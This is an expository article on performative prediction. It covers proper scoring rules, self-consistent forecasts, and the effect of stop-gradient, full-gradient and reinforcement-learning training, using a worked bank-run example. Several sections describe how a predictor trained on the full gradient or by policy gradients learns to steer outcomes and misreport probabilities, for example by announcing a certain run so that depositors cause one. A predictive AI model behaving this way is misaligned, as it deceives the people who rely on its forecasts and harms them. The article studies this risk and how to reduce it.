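# Whether stop-gradient training makes a predictor indifferent to its own influence on outcomes

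## Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A performative prediction is a forecast that affects the event it describes. It can help make itself true, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. It can also make itself false, as when a traffic service reports that a road is quiet and drivers switch to it until it fills. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives both examples.

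A predictor with this kind of influence can score well either by describing the world accurately or by pushing it into a state that is easier to describe. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Steering is a worry for anyone who hopes to use a very capable AI system as an oracle, meaning a system that makes forecasts and does not pursue goals of its own. One remedy is to hold the outcome fixed during training when calculating how the forecast should have differed, so that the predictor never gets credit for moving the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) suggests that a model trained this way could be safer, because its forecasts are honest and it does not choose between possible futures to serve a goal. Whether such a model is indifferent to its own influence depends on what "indifferent"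 means and on some mathematics, starting with how forecasts are scored.

### Grading a probability

A probability forecast is a number p between 0 and 1. The event then either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), so a single outcome almost never proves the forecast right or wrong. Rain on a day with a 30% forecast is no scandal. Meteorologists had argued about how to check weather forecasts of any kind for more than half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the case of probabilities at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no event, the rule that now bears his name is the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

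loss = (p − y)²

A lower loss is better. Many authors instead use the negative of the loss, called a score, for which higher is better. The two conventions are otherwise equivalent.

The squared distance has a property that a cruder measure would lack. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability q and considers reporting p. With probability q the loss will be (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it will be p². The expected loss is therefore

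q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is and does not depend on p. So the forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting q. With q = 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 or 0.5 raises the loss to 0.25.

By contrast, when q = 0.7, the plain distance |p − y| has expected value 0.7 − 0.4p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1. A forecaster graded on that distance does best by claiming certainty, even though she is only 70% sure.

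A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting her true belief, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses this definition, which makes precise how these rules encourage honesty. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the logarithmic score with its sign reversed is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

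All of this assumes that q stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. That is why q(1 − q) does not depend on p and dropped out of the forecaster's decision. John McCarthy explicitly assumed in his 1956 paper on scoring rules that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Most later work takes this for granted, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). The assumption is reasonable for a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but not for a forecast of a bank run, which can itself lead depositors to withdraw their money.

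### The response function

We can drop the assumption by replacing the fixed number q with a *response function* f, where f(p) is the actual probability of the event once the forecast p is published. For rain, f is constant. It increases with p if higher forecasts make the event more likely, as on the video site, and decreases if they make it less likely.

A forecast is *self-consistent*, or a *fixed point* of f, if f(p) = p. Such a forecast is accurate after it has influenced the outcome, which is the only kind of accuracy that readers of a public forecast can use. If p and f(p) are far apart, a published 20% might mean a real probability of 5% or 80%. For that reason, Oesterheld and colleagues use the fixed point as their standard of honesty. Research on performative prediction in machine learning has a broader term, *performatively stable*, for a model that best fits the outcomes it brings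 about.

It isn't obvious that a self-consistent forecast exists. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, two papers countered this view by using fixed-point theorems to show that a correct public prediction can exist. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published lead may draw voters to the favourite or to the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them.

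For a single yes-or-no event, the gap f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, because f(p) is a probability and must lie between 0 and 1. If f has no jumps, the gap must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, which means f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this by pointing out that nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without touching the diagonal, unless they lift the pencil. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for events with more than two outcomes.

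The result proves that a correct forecast exists but gives no practical method for finding one, a gap that Perdomo stresses. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, adds that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how much the public will believe the forecast.

The proof also requires f to be continuous, an assumption critics have attacked. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel, who in 1995 judged continuous reactions so unlike real social life that the theorem would rarely apply. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which continuity fails. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 wave is above 0.5, and otherwise do nothing. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. Every forecast up to 0.5 therefore leads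 to a wave and every higher forecast prevents one, so no forecast is correct.

Henshel's objection seems strongest where one decision-maker follows a known rule, and weaker for elections and markets, the cases the 1954 papers addressed. If the officials' threshold instead varied each time, and was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of a wave would fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the forecast rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and a forecast of 0.5 would be exactly right. A crowd of people with different thresholds would smooth the response similarly. Large systems have other difficulties, though. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data.

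There are also two ways around a jump in f. Boeken and colleagues propose that the forecaster publish two probabilities of a wave, one with distancing and one without. Neither number changes when the officials react, so both can be correct. Perdomo lets the forecaster randomize, and proves that she can then efficiently produce forecasts that are right on average, even if f jumps. In the original Covid-19 case, a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.501 will see a wave half the time, which almost exactly matches her average forecast, although each individual forecast is still badly wrong.

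### A bank with three accurate forecasts

A worked example from Oesterheld and colleagues makes the rest easier to follow. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at p = 0.1, p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, so these are the three fixed points. Everywhere else the actual probability differs from the published one:

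| Published forecast p | Actual probability of a run f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.772 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

A forecast of 0.1 reassures depositors. Most leave their money where it is, and a run happens about one time in ten, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the newspaper. A forecast of 0.9 alarms them, so they rush to withdraw before others do, and a run happens nine times in ten. A forecast of 0.6 leaves depositors split. It is just as accurate as the other two but less stable. If the newspaper publishes 0.5 instead, the actual probability drops to 0.476, and if it publishes 0.7, the probability rises to 0.718. In both cases, the actual probability ends up further from 0.6 than the published forecast is.

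The curve rises because each depositor wants to do what the others do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and contrasts them with people who do the opposite of what they expect everyone else to do. In this account, a bank run is the pure case of the first type and a traffic jam is the pure case of the second. Trackers make a correct public forecast possible even where a correct private one isn't, because a public forecast can determine what they all do if they fully believe it.

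If runs follow nine in ten of the newspaper's forecasts of 0.9, its record looks excellent, and nothing in it would reveal that 0.9 was one of three options. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, make the same criticism of self-fulfilling prophecies in fields such as policing and credit scoring. When a prediction makes itself true, there is no error signal, so people and machines overlook any mistake behind it. The difference between 0.1 and 0.9 matters a great deal to the depositors, but accuracy doesn't favor either forecast, so it remains unclear which of the three a trained predictor would settle on.

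The cubic formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real bank. Response functions for real public forecasts are mostly unknown. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) looks at prediction markets, where prices serve as public probabilities and can move very fast. In April 2024, for example, the implied chance of a June interest-rate cut by the US Federal Reserve fell from roughly 50% to 19.4% in a day after a high inflation figure. The paper predicts self-fulfilling effects mainly where no rival signal, such as a poll or an expert consensus, competes with the price, but it leaves the size of the effect as an open empirical question.

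### Gradient descent and the stop-gradient

Modern predictors learn by *gradient descent*. A predictor is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network may have many billions of them. After each forecast and outcome, the training program computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest case, the predictor's only parameter is the forecast p itself, and the event has a fixed probability of 0.7. The slope of the expected quadratic loss is then 2(p − 0.7). At p = 0.3 the slope is −0.8, so with a step size of 0.1 the forecast moves up to 0.38. The next step moves it to 0.444, and further steps bring it closer to 0.7. In a neural network, the training program uses the chain rule of calculus to pass the same slope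 back from the loss to the forecast, and from the forecast to every parameter that helped produce it.

A *stop-gradient* is an instruction that keeps a quantity's value but sets its derivative to zero. Programmers write it as `detach` or `stop_gradient`, depending on the software. For example, the expression x · x has a value of 9 and a slope of 6 at x = 3. With a stop-gradient on one of the two factors, the value is still 9, but the slope is 3 because the program treats that factor as the constant 3.

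In the bank example, the forecast p affects the loss (p − y)² both directly and through the outcome y, because depositors read p before they act. If the training program contains a simulation of the depositors, it can account for both effects and calculate how a slightly higher forecast would have changed the bank run itself. The resulting gradient is the *full gradient*. With a stop-gradient on the outcome, the program accounts only for the direct effect. The depositors react exactly as before and the loss has the same value, but the gradient no longer includes the part that came from their reaction, called the *influence term*.

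Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same stop-gradient procedure without referring to code. It holds fixed the probability that the current forecast brings about, chooses the forecast that scores best against that probability, and repeats with the new forecast.

Often nobody has to write the stop-gradient instruction, because ordinary supervised training on recorded outcomes has the same effect, whether or not anyone intends it. If the newspaper trains its system on a file of past forecasts and outcomes, each outcome is stored as a 0 or a 1. The software has no formula for how the newspaper's readers respond to a forecast, so it treats the outcome as a constant by default.

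### What "indifferent" could mean

The claim that stop-gradient training makes a predictor indifferent to its own influence can be about the training signal, the forecast, or the model, and each version needs different evidence.

As a claim about the training signal, indifference means that no update reinforces a forecast for changing the outcome. One can check this by deriving the gradient and seeing which terms it contains.

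As a claim about the forecast, indifference means that the predictor ends up at a self-consistent forecast, where f(p) = p, rather than at the *performatively optimal* one, which has the lowest loss once the forecast's own effect is counted. Anyone can test this from outside by publishing the forecast many times and counting how often a run follows. Training that gives no credit for influence doesn't guarantee self-consistency. Under the officials' rule with the sharp threshold, no self-consistent forecast exists, so training can't reach one. Self-consistency also doesn't rule out a goal of influencing the outcome, since a predictor that aimed to make the bank fail could publish 0.9 and be perfectly accurate.

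As a claim about the model, indifference means that the predictor is *consequence-blind*: it computes its answer without considering what the answer will do. Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster is not consequence-blind, because he finds the right number by working out how the public will respond to each number he might announce, even if he has no wish to influence the public. A neural network that arrived at 0.9 through many rounds of training might contain a similar calculation, or it might only have learned that runs are common at this bank. The published figure would be the same in both cases. The stop-gradient can't settle the matter directly either, because it is used only during training and not when the finished model answers a question. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an oracle would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all, and they state clearly that reporting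 fixed points is a weaker property.

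## What a stop-gradient removes from the loss

When a forecast influences the event, the event happens with probability f(p) instead of a fixed probability q. The expected quadratic loss of publishing p is then

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

The forecast affects this loss both directly and through f(p), and the product rule of calculus gives one piece of the slope for each route:

L′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

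Here f′(p) is the slope of the response function, or how far the actual probability moves for each unit of change in the forecast.

The term 2(p − f(p)) comes from varying p inside the two squares while treating f(p) as a constant. We call it the accuracy term because it is the slope 2(p − q) for an ordinary weather forecast, with f(p) in place of q. The influence term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), comes from holding the squares constant and varying the probabilities that multiply them.

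The influence term is the forecaster's power over the event, f′(p), multiplied by her stake in it, 1 − 2p. If she has published 0.9, her loss will be 0.01 if the bank run happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so a run lowers her loss by 0.8. This stake comes entirely from having said that a run was likely. If she had published 0.5, her loss would be 0.25 either way and the influence term would be zero.

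A stop-gradient on the outcome removes the influence term from the gradient. The remaining accuracy term is zero only at a self-consistent forecast, where f(p) = p. It pushes a forecast of 0 upward unless f(0) = 0, and a forecast of 1 downward unless f(1) = 1, so training can't settle at either end of the range unless the forecast there is self-consistent. Whether training with a stop-gradient settles depends on the shape of f, but if it does, it settles on a self-consistent forecast. The full gradient usually isn't zero there, because it includes the influence term.

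None of this depends on the quadratic rule. For any smooth proper score, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability p, and let g(p) be the slope of G. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the full gradient of the expected score is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p)

and that a stop-gradient leaves only g′(p)(f(p) − p). The signs are reversed because a higher score is better. As long as g′(p) is positive, the remaining piece is again zero only at self-consistent forecasts. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient in the same way for predictive models in general, which may influence a whole population of data instead of one event.

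### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020), in the original paper on performative prediction, define the targets of the two gradients by separating the forecast that people hear from the forecast that gets graded. For a single event, let

D(p, r) = f(p)(1 − r)² + (1 − f(p))r²

This is the expected loss of the forecast r in a world where the public has heard p. A forecast p is performatively stable if, once p is published, no other forecast r would have a lower expected loss. It is performatively optimal if it minimizes L(p) = D(p, p), which evaluates each candidate in the world that publishing it would create.

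Under a strictly proper score, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. Once the public has heard p, the event has probability f(p), whatever r is. Because the score is strictly proper, the single best r is f(p). So r = p is the best choice exactly when p = f(p).

The proof assumes that the predictor can report any probability for each question separately. Suppose instead that a predictor has only one parameter and must publish the same probability p for two banks with different response functions. Stop-gradient training then settles where p equals the average of the two actual probabilities, which may be wrong for both banks. A large neural network can vary its forecasts far more from question to question, but the result still describes an ideal predictor with no such constraint.

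Stable and optimal forecasts differ in an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, where a coin's bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of their constants, the coin lands heads with probability f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p for a forecast p. The stable forecast is 0.75, which matches the 75% of flips that then land heads. The optimal forecast is 0.833, although only 76.7% of flips then land heads. Raising the forecast from 0.75 to 0.833 moves it further from the coin's true probability of heads but makes the coin slightly more predictable, and the expected loss falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

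An optimal forecast can also exist when no stable forecast does. Under the officials' rule with the sharp threshold, every forecast of a Covid-19 wave is wrong, but a forecast of 0.5 has the lowest loss, 0.25.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when outcomes respond only weakly to the model and the loss curves sharply enough. For the coin, their result guarantees a gap of at most 0.2, and the actual gap is 0.083. For the bank, where the slope of f exceeds 1.2 at its steepest, the bound is more than 1, so it doesn't restrict the gap between two predictions that both lie between 0 and 1.

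### The bank run with and without the cut

The following table shows both gradients for the bank run. Descent lowers the forecast when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative.

| Published forecast p | Actual probability f(p) | Expected loss | Accuracy term | Influence term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.078 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
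| 0.55 | 0.538 | 0.249 | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | 0.11 | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The honest forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected Brier loss of 0.09. The newspaper would get the lowest expected loss of any forecast, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain. Depositors would then cause a run with probability 0.946, so the newspaper would be overstating the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

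Suppose training starts with a forecast of 0.55. The probability of a run is then 0.538, slightly below the forecast, so the accuracy term is positive and stop-gradient descent lowers the forecast. With a step size of 0.1, the next forecast is 0.548. The actual probability stays below the forecast until the forecast settles at 0.1, where the bank suffers a run one time in ten. In full-gradient descent from the same start, the influence term is about five times as large as the accuracy term and has the opposite sign, so the next forecast is 0.560. Later steps raise it to 1, where the bank almost always suffers a run.

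The full gradient can also lead away from a run. From any starting forecast below about 0.516, it leads down to 0.031, where the newspaper announces a 3% risk but the real risk is 8%. Whether the forecast rises or falls, the full gradient pushes it past the honest value toward the nearer extreme, where the outcome is easier to predict.

Stop-gradient training can increase the measured loss. If the newspaper's system starts with a forecast of 1, the accuracy term lowers the forecast to 0.9, and the expected loss rises from 0.054 to 0.09. A developer who watched only the average loss might conclude that training had gone wrong, although the forecasts had become accurate.

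The logarithmic rule gives a milder version of the same result. Its loss is infinite if the forecast is 1 and no run follows, so certainty is no longer the best choice. The loss-minimizing forecast is about 0.97, which produces a run about 94% of the time. That is still above 0.9, and the outcome for depositors is nearly the same.

### Why ordinary training already has the cut

Training on recorded outcomes leaves out the influence term even when nobody writes a stop-gradient, as a small calculation shows.

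Suppose the system publishes 0.55 many times. Whenever a run follows, the software computes the slope of (p − 1)², which is −0.9. Whenever no run follows, it computes the slope of p², which is 1.1. Runs follow 53.8% of the time, so the average slope is

0.538 × (−0.9) + 0.462 × 1.1 ≈ 0.024

This is the accuracy term from the table, before rounding. The influence term is missing because ordinary training takes the slope of the loss for each outcome and then averages. The full gradient first averages over the outcomes, using probabilities that depend on p, and then takes the slope, so it also accounts for how a different forecast would have changed how often each outcome occurred. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the difference as placing the gradient inside or outside the expectation. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) similarly says that repeated retraining essentially ignores the part of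 the gradient that reflects the model's effects.

The record also lacks the information needed for the influence term. Outcomes that followed forecasts of 0.55 show how depositors respond to that forecast, but not how they would have responded to 0.56. Researchers who want the performatively optimal model have to estimate that response. Izzo, Ying and Zou use data from successive deployments to estimate how the data distribution shifts with the model's parameters. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates the shift by nudging each parameter slightly up and down and comparing the results.

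For the newspaper, that could mean publishing 0.54 on some occasions and 0.56 on others. A run follows 52.6% of the time after the first forecast and 55.1% of the time after the second. The newspaper would need more than 3,000 forecasts of each kind, and so thousands of bank runs, before the difference reached two standard errors.

Some estimators of the influence term are less noisy than others. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) derives the term as an average of the loss multiplied by the slope of the outcome's log-probability. For a single event, this equals f′(p)(1 − 2p), as before. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) finds that the estimator based on this formula becomes less reliable when the model's effect is strong. It proposes an alternative that expresses each data point as a function of the model's parameters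 and differentiates that function directly. These methods all take deliberate effort, so a developer who trains on recorded outcomes is unlikely to restore the influence term by accident.

### Why reinforcement learning puts influence back

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward or a loss for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. If publishing a forecast is the action, training again includes the influence term, and nobody has to estimate f.

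The simplest version is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each action directly. Suppose the newspaper's system publishes 1 with probability w and 0.9 otherwise. Its expected loss is

0.054w + 0.09(1 − w)

The slope with respect to w is −0.036, so training increases w until the system always forecasts a run with probability 1. The program can do this without the formula by lowering the probability of each forecast it makes in proportion to the loss that follows. Over many rounds, the reductions for 0.9 outweigh those for 1. The losses after a forecast of 1 reflect how depositors acted after reading it, so the comparison includes the forecast's effect on them.

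Ordinary training on the same record would do the opposite. It would lower the forecasts of 1, which were 5.4 points too high, and leave the forecasts of 0.9, which were right, unchanged. The scoring rule, depositors and data are the same in both cases, and only the method of calculating the update differs.

If the system instead adds a little random noise to its forecast, a policy-gradient method estimates the full slope of L, including both terms. This is why Treutlein and Hudson warn in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that differentiating the expected score with policy gradients would again lead to performatively optimal forecasts.

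They give the same warning about learning a value for each possible forecast, known as a Q-function. In the bank example, the system would publish various forecasts at random and record the average loss that followed each. The averages would approach 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1, 0.24 for 0.6, 0.09 for 0.9 and 0.054 for 1. If the system then publishes the forecast with the lowest average loss, it publishes 1. Each average is calculated in the ordinary way from recorded outcomes, but comparing the averages takes the system's influence into account, because each reflects what happens after a different forecast is published.

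The difference between the two methods matters only if people see the forecasts before the event. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a forecasting system on questions whose answers were settled years ago, the response function is flat (f′(p) = 0), so both methods favor the same honest forecasts.

### How far loss-optimal forecasts stray

A developer's choice of gradient matters partly because the forecast with the lowest loss is almost never honest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth response function is drawn at random, then with probability one, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and optimal.

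The theorem holds because the full gradient must be zero at any optimum between 0 and 1. If the forecast is also self-consistent, the accuracy term is zero, so the influence term must be zero too. That requires either that f is flat at that point or that the forecaster has no stake there, which under the quadratic rule means p = 0.5. A randomly drawn curve has zero probability of meeting either condition exactly. The theorem's assumptions exclude events that the forecast can't affect, such as tomorrow's rain, where honesty is optimal. The theorem also doesn't show how large the error is.

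To find the size, set the full gradient to zero and rearrange. Under the quadratic rule, an optimal forecast between 0 and 1 has an error of

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5)

Under the quadratic rule, the error is the slope of the response multiplied by the forecast's distance from 0.5. For the coin, it is 0.2 × 0.333, or 6.7 percentage points. The error is at most half the slope, so a forecaster with little influence can't gain from a large lie. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for any smooth, strictly proper score and any number of outcomes. Under the logarithmic rule, the limit for a yes-or-no event is about 0.22 times the slope. If raising the forecast by one point moves the true probability by a quarter of a point, the worst possible error is 12.5 points under the quadratic rule and 5.6 under the logarithmic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested straight-line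 response functions with different slopes, and the worst errors under both rules reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5.

A forecast can have a small error and still be far from the self-consistent one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a response function with a slope of 0.97 up to its only fixed point, at 0.8, and flat above it. The self-consistent forecast of 0.8 has a quadratic loss of 0.16. If the forecaster announces 0 instead, the event happens 2.4% of the time instead of 80%, so her forecast is almost accurate and her loss is only 0.024. As the slope approaches 1, the distance between the optimal and self-consistent forecasts can grow to almost the entire range from 0 to 1.

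They also ran a simulation with five possible outcomes to see what is typical. In each run, forecasting one outcome as certain set the actual probabilities of all five to a distribution chosen at random for that outcome, and a mixed forecast set them to a mixture of these distributions. They generated 1,000 of these worlds and dropped 52 in which the calculation took more than two minutes, which left 948.

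On average, the optimal forecast was 0.100 away from the actual probabilities (its inaccuracy) and 0.152 away from the self-consistent forecast. Both figures are straight-line distances across all five probabilities. A forecast that overstates one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understates another's by 7 has an inaccuracy of about 0.1. Inaccuracy was below 0.042 in a quarter of the runs and above 0.138 in another quarter. It correlated more strongly with how lopsided the self-consistent forecast was (0.41) than with how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome (0.31).

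These averages shouldn't be read as estimates for real forecasts, because in the simulated worlds the forecast alone determines the probabilities. When an election forecast is published, the outcome also depends on the candidates, the economy and everything else voters know. The simulation does show that substantial errors can occur without a specially designed response function.

### Changing the scoring rule

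A developer might hope to keep the full gradient and choose a score under which honesty pays. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is possible. With a general proper score, the error of an optimal forecast between 0 and 1 is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

The developer can't control f′(p), but can choose a score for which g(p)/g′(p) is small everywhere. For the exponential g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K at every forecast. With K = 100 and a response function whose slope never exceeds 1, the optimal forecast is at most one percentage point off.

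The drawback of this score is that its penalty for an error depends heavily on the true probability. With K = 100, a given small error is penalized about 17 million times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a model trained on such a score may forecast much worse near 1/2, and that it wouldn't be sensible to pay a human forecaster millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. They also prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

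A predictor that is nearly honest can also still manipulate the outcome by choosing among honest forecasts. In the bank example, the exponential score is higher for honest forecasts of likely events, so the optimal forecast is close to 0.9. A reversed score that gives higher values to honest forecasts of unlikely events would move the optimum close to 0.1. A developer who knew in advance which outcome was harmful could choose the score that steers away from it, but the system would still be selecting an outcome to improve its score.

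Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, for any proper score there is some response function that makes all sufficiently accurate forecasts suboptimal. They also prove that when the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the strength of that influence.

The proof is geometric. The possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and G, the expected score for honesty, is a bowl-shaped surface above it. An exponential rule works for two outcomes because it makes the surface steepen so fast that any misreport loses more than it gains. With three outcomes, however, the surface also has contour lines, along which G is constant. Some stretch of contour is always fairly straight, and the penalty for a small misreport along it is small compared with the steepness of the surface. The proof constructs a response function in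 which moving the forecast along this stretch shifts the actual probabilities toward higher G. The forecaster then gains more from that shift than she loses by misreporting the probabilities, whatever scoring rule the developer has chosen.

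## When repeated retraining settles on a self-consistent forecast

Without the influence term, training can settle only on a self-consistent forecast, but it may never settle. Whether it does depends on how strongly and in which direction people respond to the forecast, and on how large each update is.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyze two procedures. In *repeated risk minimization*, a developer deploys a model, collects the outcomes that follow, replaces the model with the one that best fits those outcomes, and repeats. In *repeated gradient descent*, the developer takes only a single gradient step on the new outcomes before deploying again. Both procedures treat the recorded outcomes as fixed, so neither includes the influence term.

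For a single event and a strictly proper score, the best fit to outcomes that occur with probability f(p) is the forecast f(p). If each round brings enough outcomes to measure that probability exactly, full retraining simply applies the response function again and again:

p → f(p)

Under the quadratic rule, a gradient step of size η moves the forecast part of the way:

p → p + 2η(f(p) − p)

With η = 0.1, each step moves p a fifth of the way to f(p). With η = 0.5, each step moves p all the way to f(p), so the two procedures are the same.

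Repeated retraining converges quickly for the coin with f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p. Starting from a forecast of 0, it produces forecasts of 0.6, 0.72, 0.744 and 0.7488, which approach the self-consistent forecast of 0.75. The slope of f is 0.2, so each round reduces the distance from 0.75 to a fifth of what it was.

### How weak the influence must be

The main theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extends this to models with many parameters. It uses three constants.

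The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the public responds. If the model's parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of outcomes moves by at most εd. The distance between two distributions depends on how much probability must be shifted, and how far, to turn one into the other. For a yes-or-no event and a model that is just the forecast p, ε is the steepest slope of f, upward or downward.

*Joint smoothness* β means that the gradient of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data. *Strong convexity* γ means that everywhere, the slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit of movement in the parameters.

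If ε < γ/β, repeated risk minimization converges to a unique performatively stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ, so convergence is linear.

The proof compares two deployed models a distance d apart. Their outcome distributions differ by at most εd, so the loss gradients computed on the two distributions differ by at most βεd at any given model. Because the slope of the loss rises by at least γ per unit of distance, the models retrained on these distributions are at most βεd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

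Under the quadratic rule, β and γ are both 2, so for a single event the condition is that the slope of f stays below 1 in absolute value everywhere. The coin meets this condition, but the bank doesn't, because the slope of its response function reaches about 1.245. The bank also has three self-consistent forecasts rather than a unique one.

Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions fails. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show what happens without strong convexity by using a loss that is linear in the parameter. The distance |p − y| is also linear in p, and it can also keep retraining from settling. Suppose the probability of an event falls from 0.51 when the forecast is 0 to 0.49 when the forecast is 1. After a forecast of 0, the event is more likely than not, so the forecast with the smallest expected distance is 1, but after a forecast of 1, the event is less likely than not, so the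 best forecast is 0. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although the forecast can change the true probability by only two percentage points.

Without joint smoothness, a small shift in the data can change the gradient sharply and move the best fit a long way, even when the loss is strongly convex. If ε reaches γ/β, retraining can overshoot the self-consistent forecast and land just as far away on the other side. With f(p) = 1 − p, for example, retraining moves a forecast of 0.3 to 0.7 and then back to 0.3.

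Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that the guaranteed rate can't be improved for retraining on the latest data alone. For some problems that meet the theorem's conditions, such as the simple case of the coin, at least a fraction εβ/γ of the error remains after each round.

Real datasets are finite, so retraining doesn't settle exactly. If the coin's forecaster retrained on 100 flips at a time, her forecasts would keep varying around 0.75, typically by about four percentage points. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that with enough data the model stays close to the stable point, but the amount of data their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of variables in each data point.

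### Overshooting, and why small steps prevent it

The theorem limits the slope of f everywhere. Near one particular self-consistent forecast, the requirement is weaker, and it differs between the two procedures.

Suppose the forecast is a small distance e from a self-consistent one. The actual probability is then about f′e from it, where f′ is the slope of f at that point. Full retraining multiplies the error by f′. A gradient step multiplies it by

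1 − 2η(1 − f′)

The error shrinks if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which for full retraining requires |f′| < 1. Gradient descent requires only that f′ < 1 and that the step size is below 1/(1 − f′), so a small enough step size works however steeply f falls.

Consider a traffic service that publishes the probability p that a road will jam. Drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high and crowd onto it when the forecast is low, so that

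f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(8(p − 0.5)))

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, where the slope of f is −2. Both procedures start from 0.4:

| Round | Full retraining | Gradient steps, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.458 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.483 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 0.493 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.497 |
| 5 | 0.977 | 0.499 |
| 6 | 0.022 | 0.500 |

Full retraining makes the forecast alternate between about 0.02 and 0.98, and the road almost always does the opposite of what the service announces. The expected loss is 0.94 per forecast, compared with 0.25 for a permanent forecast of 0.5. Each gradient step multiplies the forecast's distance from 0.5 by about 0.4, so the forecast converges to 0.5. With a step size above 1/3, the gradient steps would overshoot too.

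Taking smaller steps doesn't make training settle on a self-consistent forecast where f′ is greater than 1. At the bank's forecast of 0.6, f′ is 1.225, so any update toward the recorded outcomes moves a nearby forecast further from 0.6, and neither procedure settles there.

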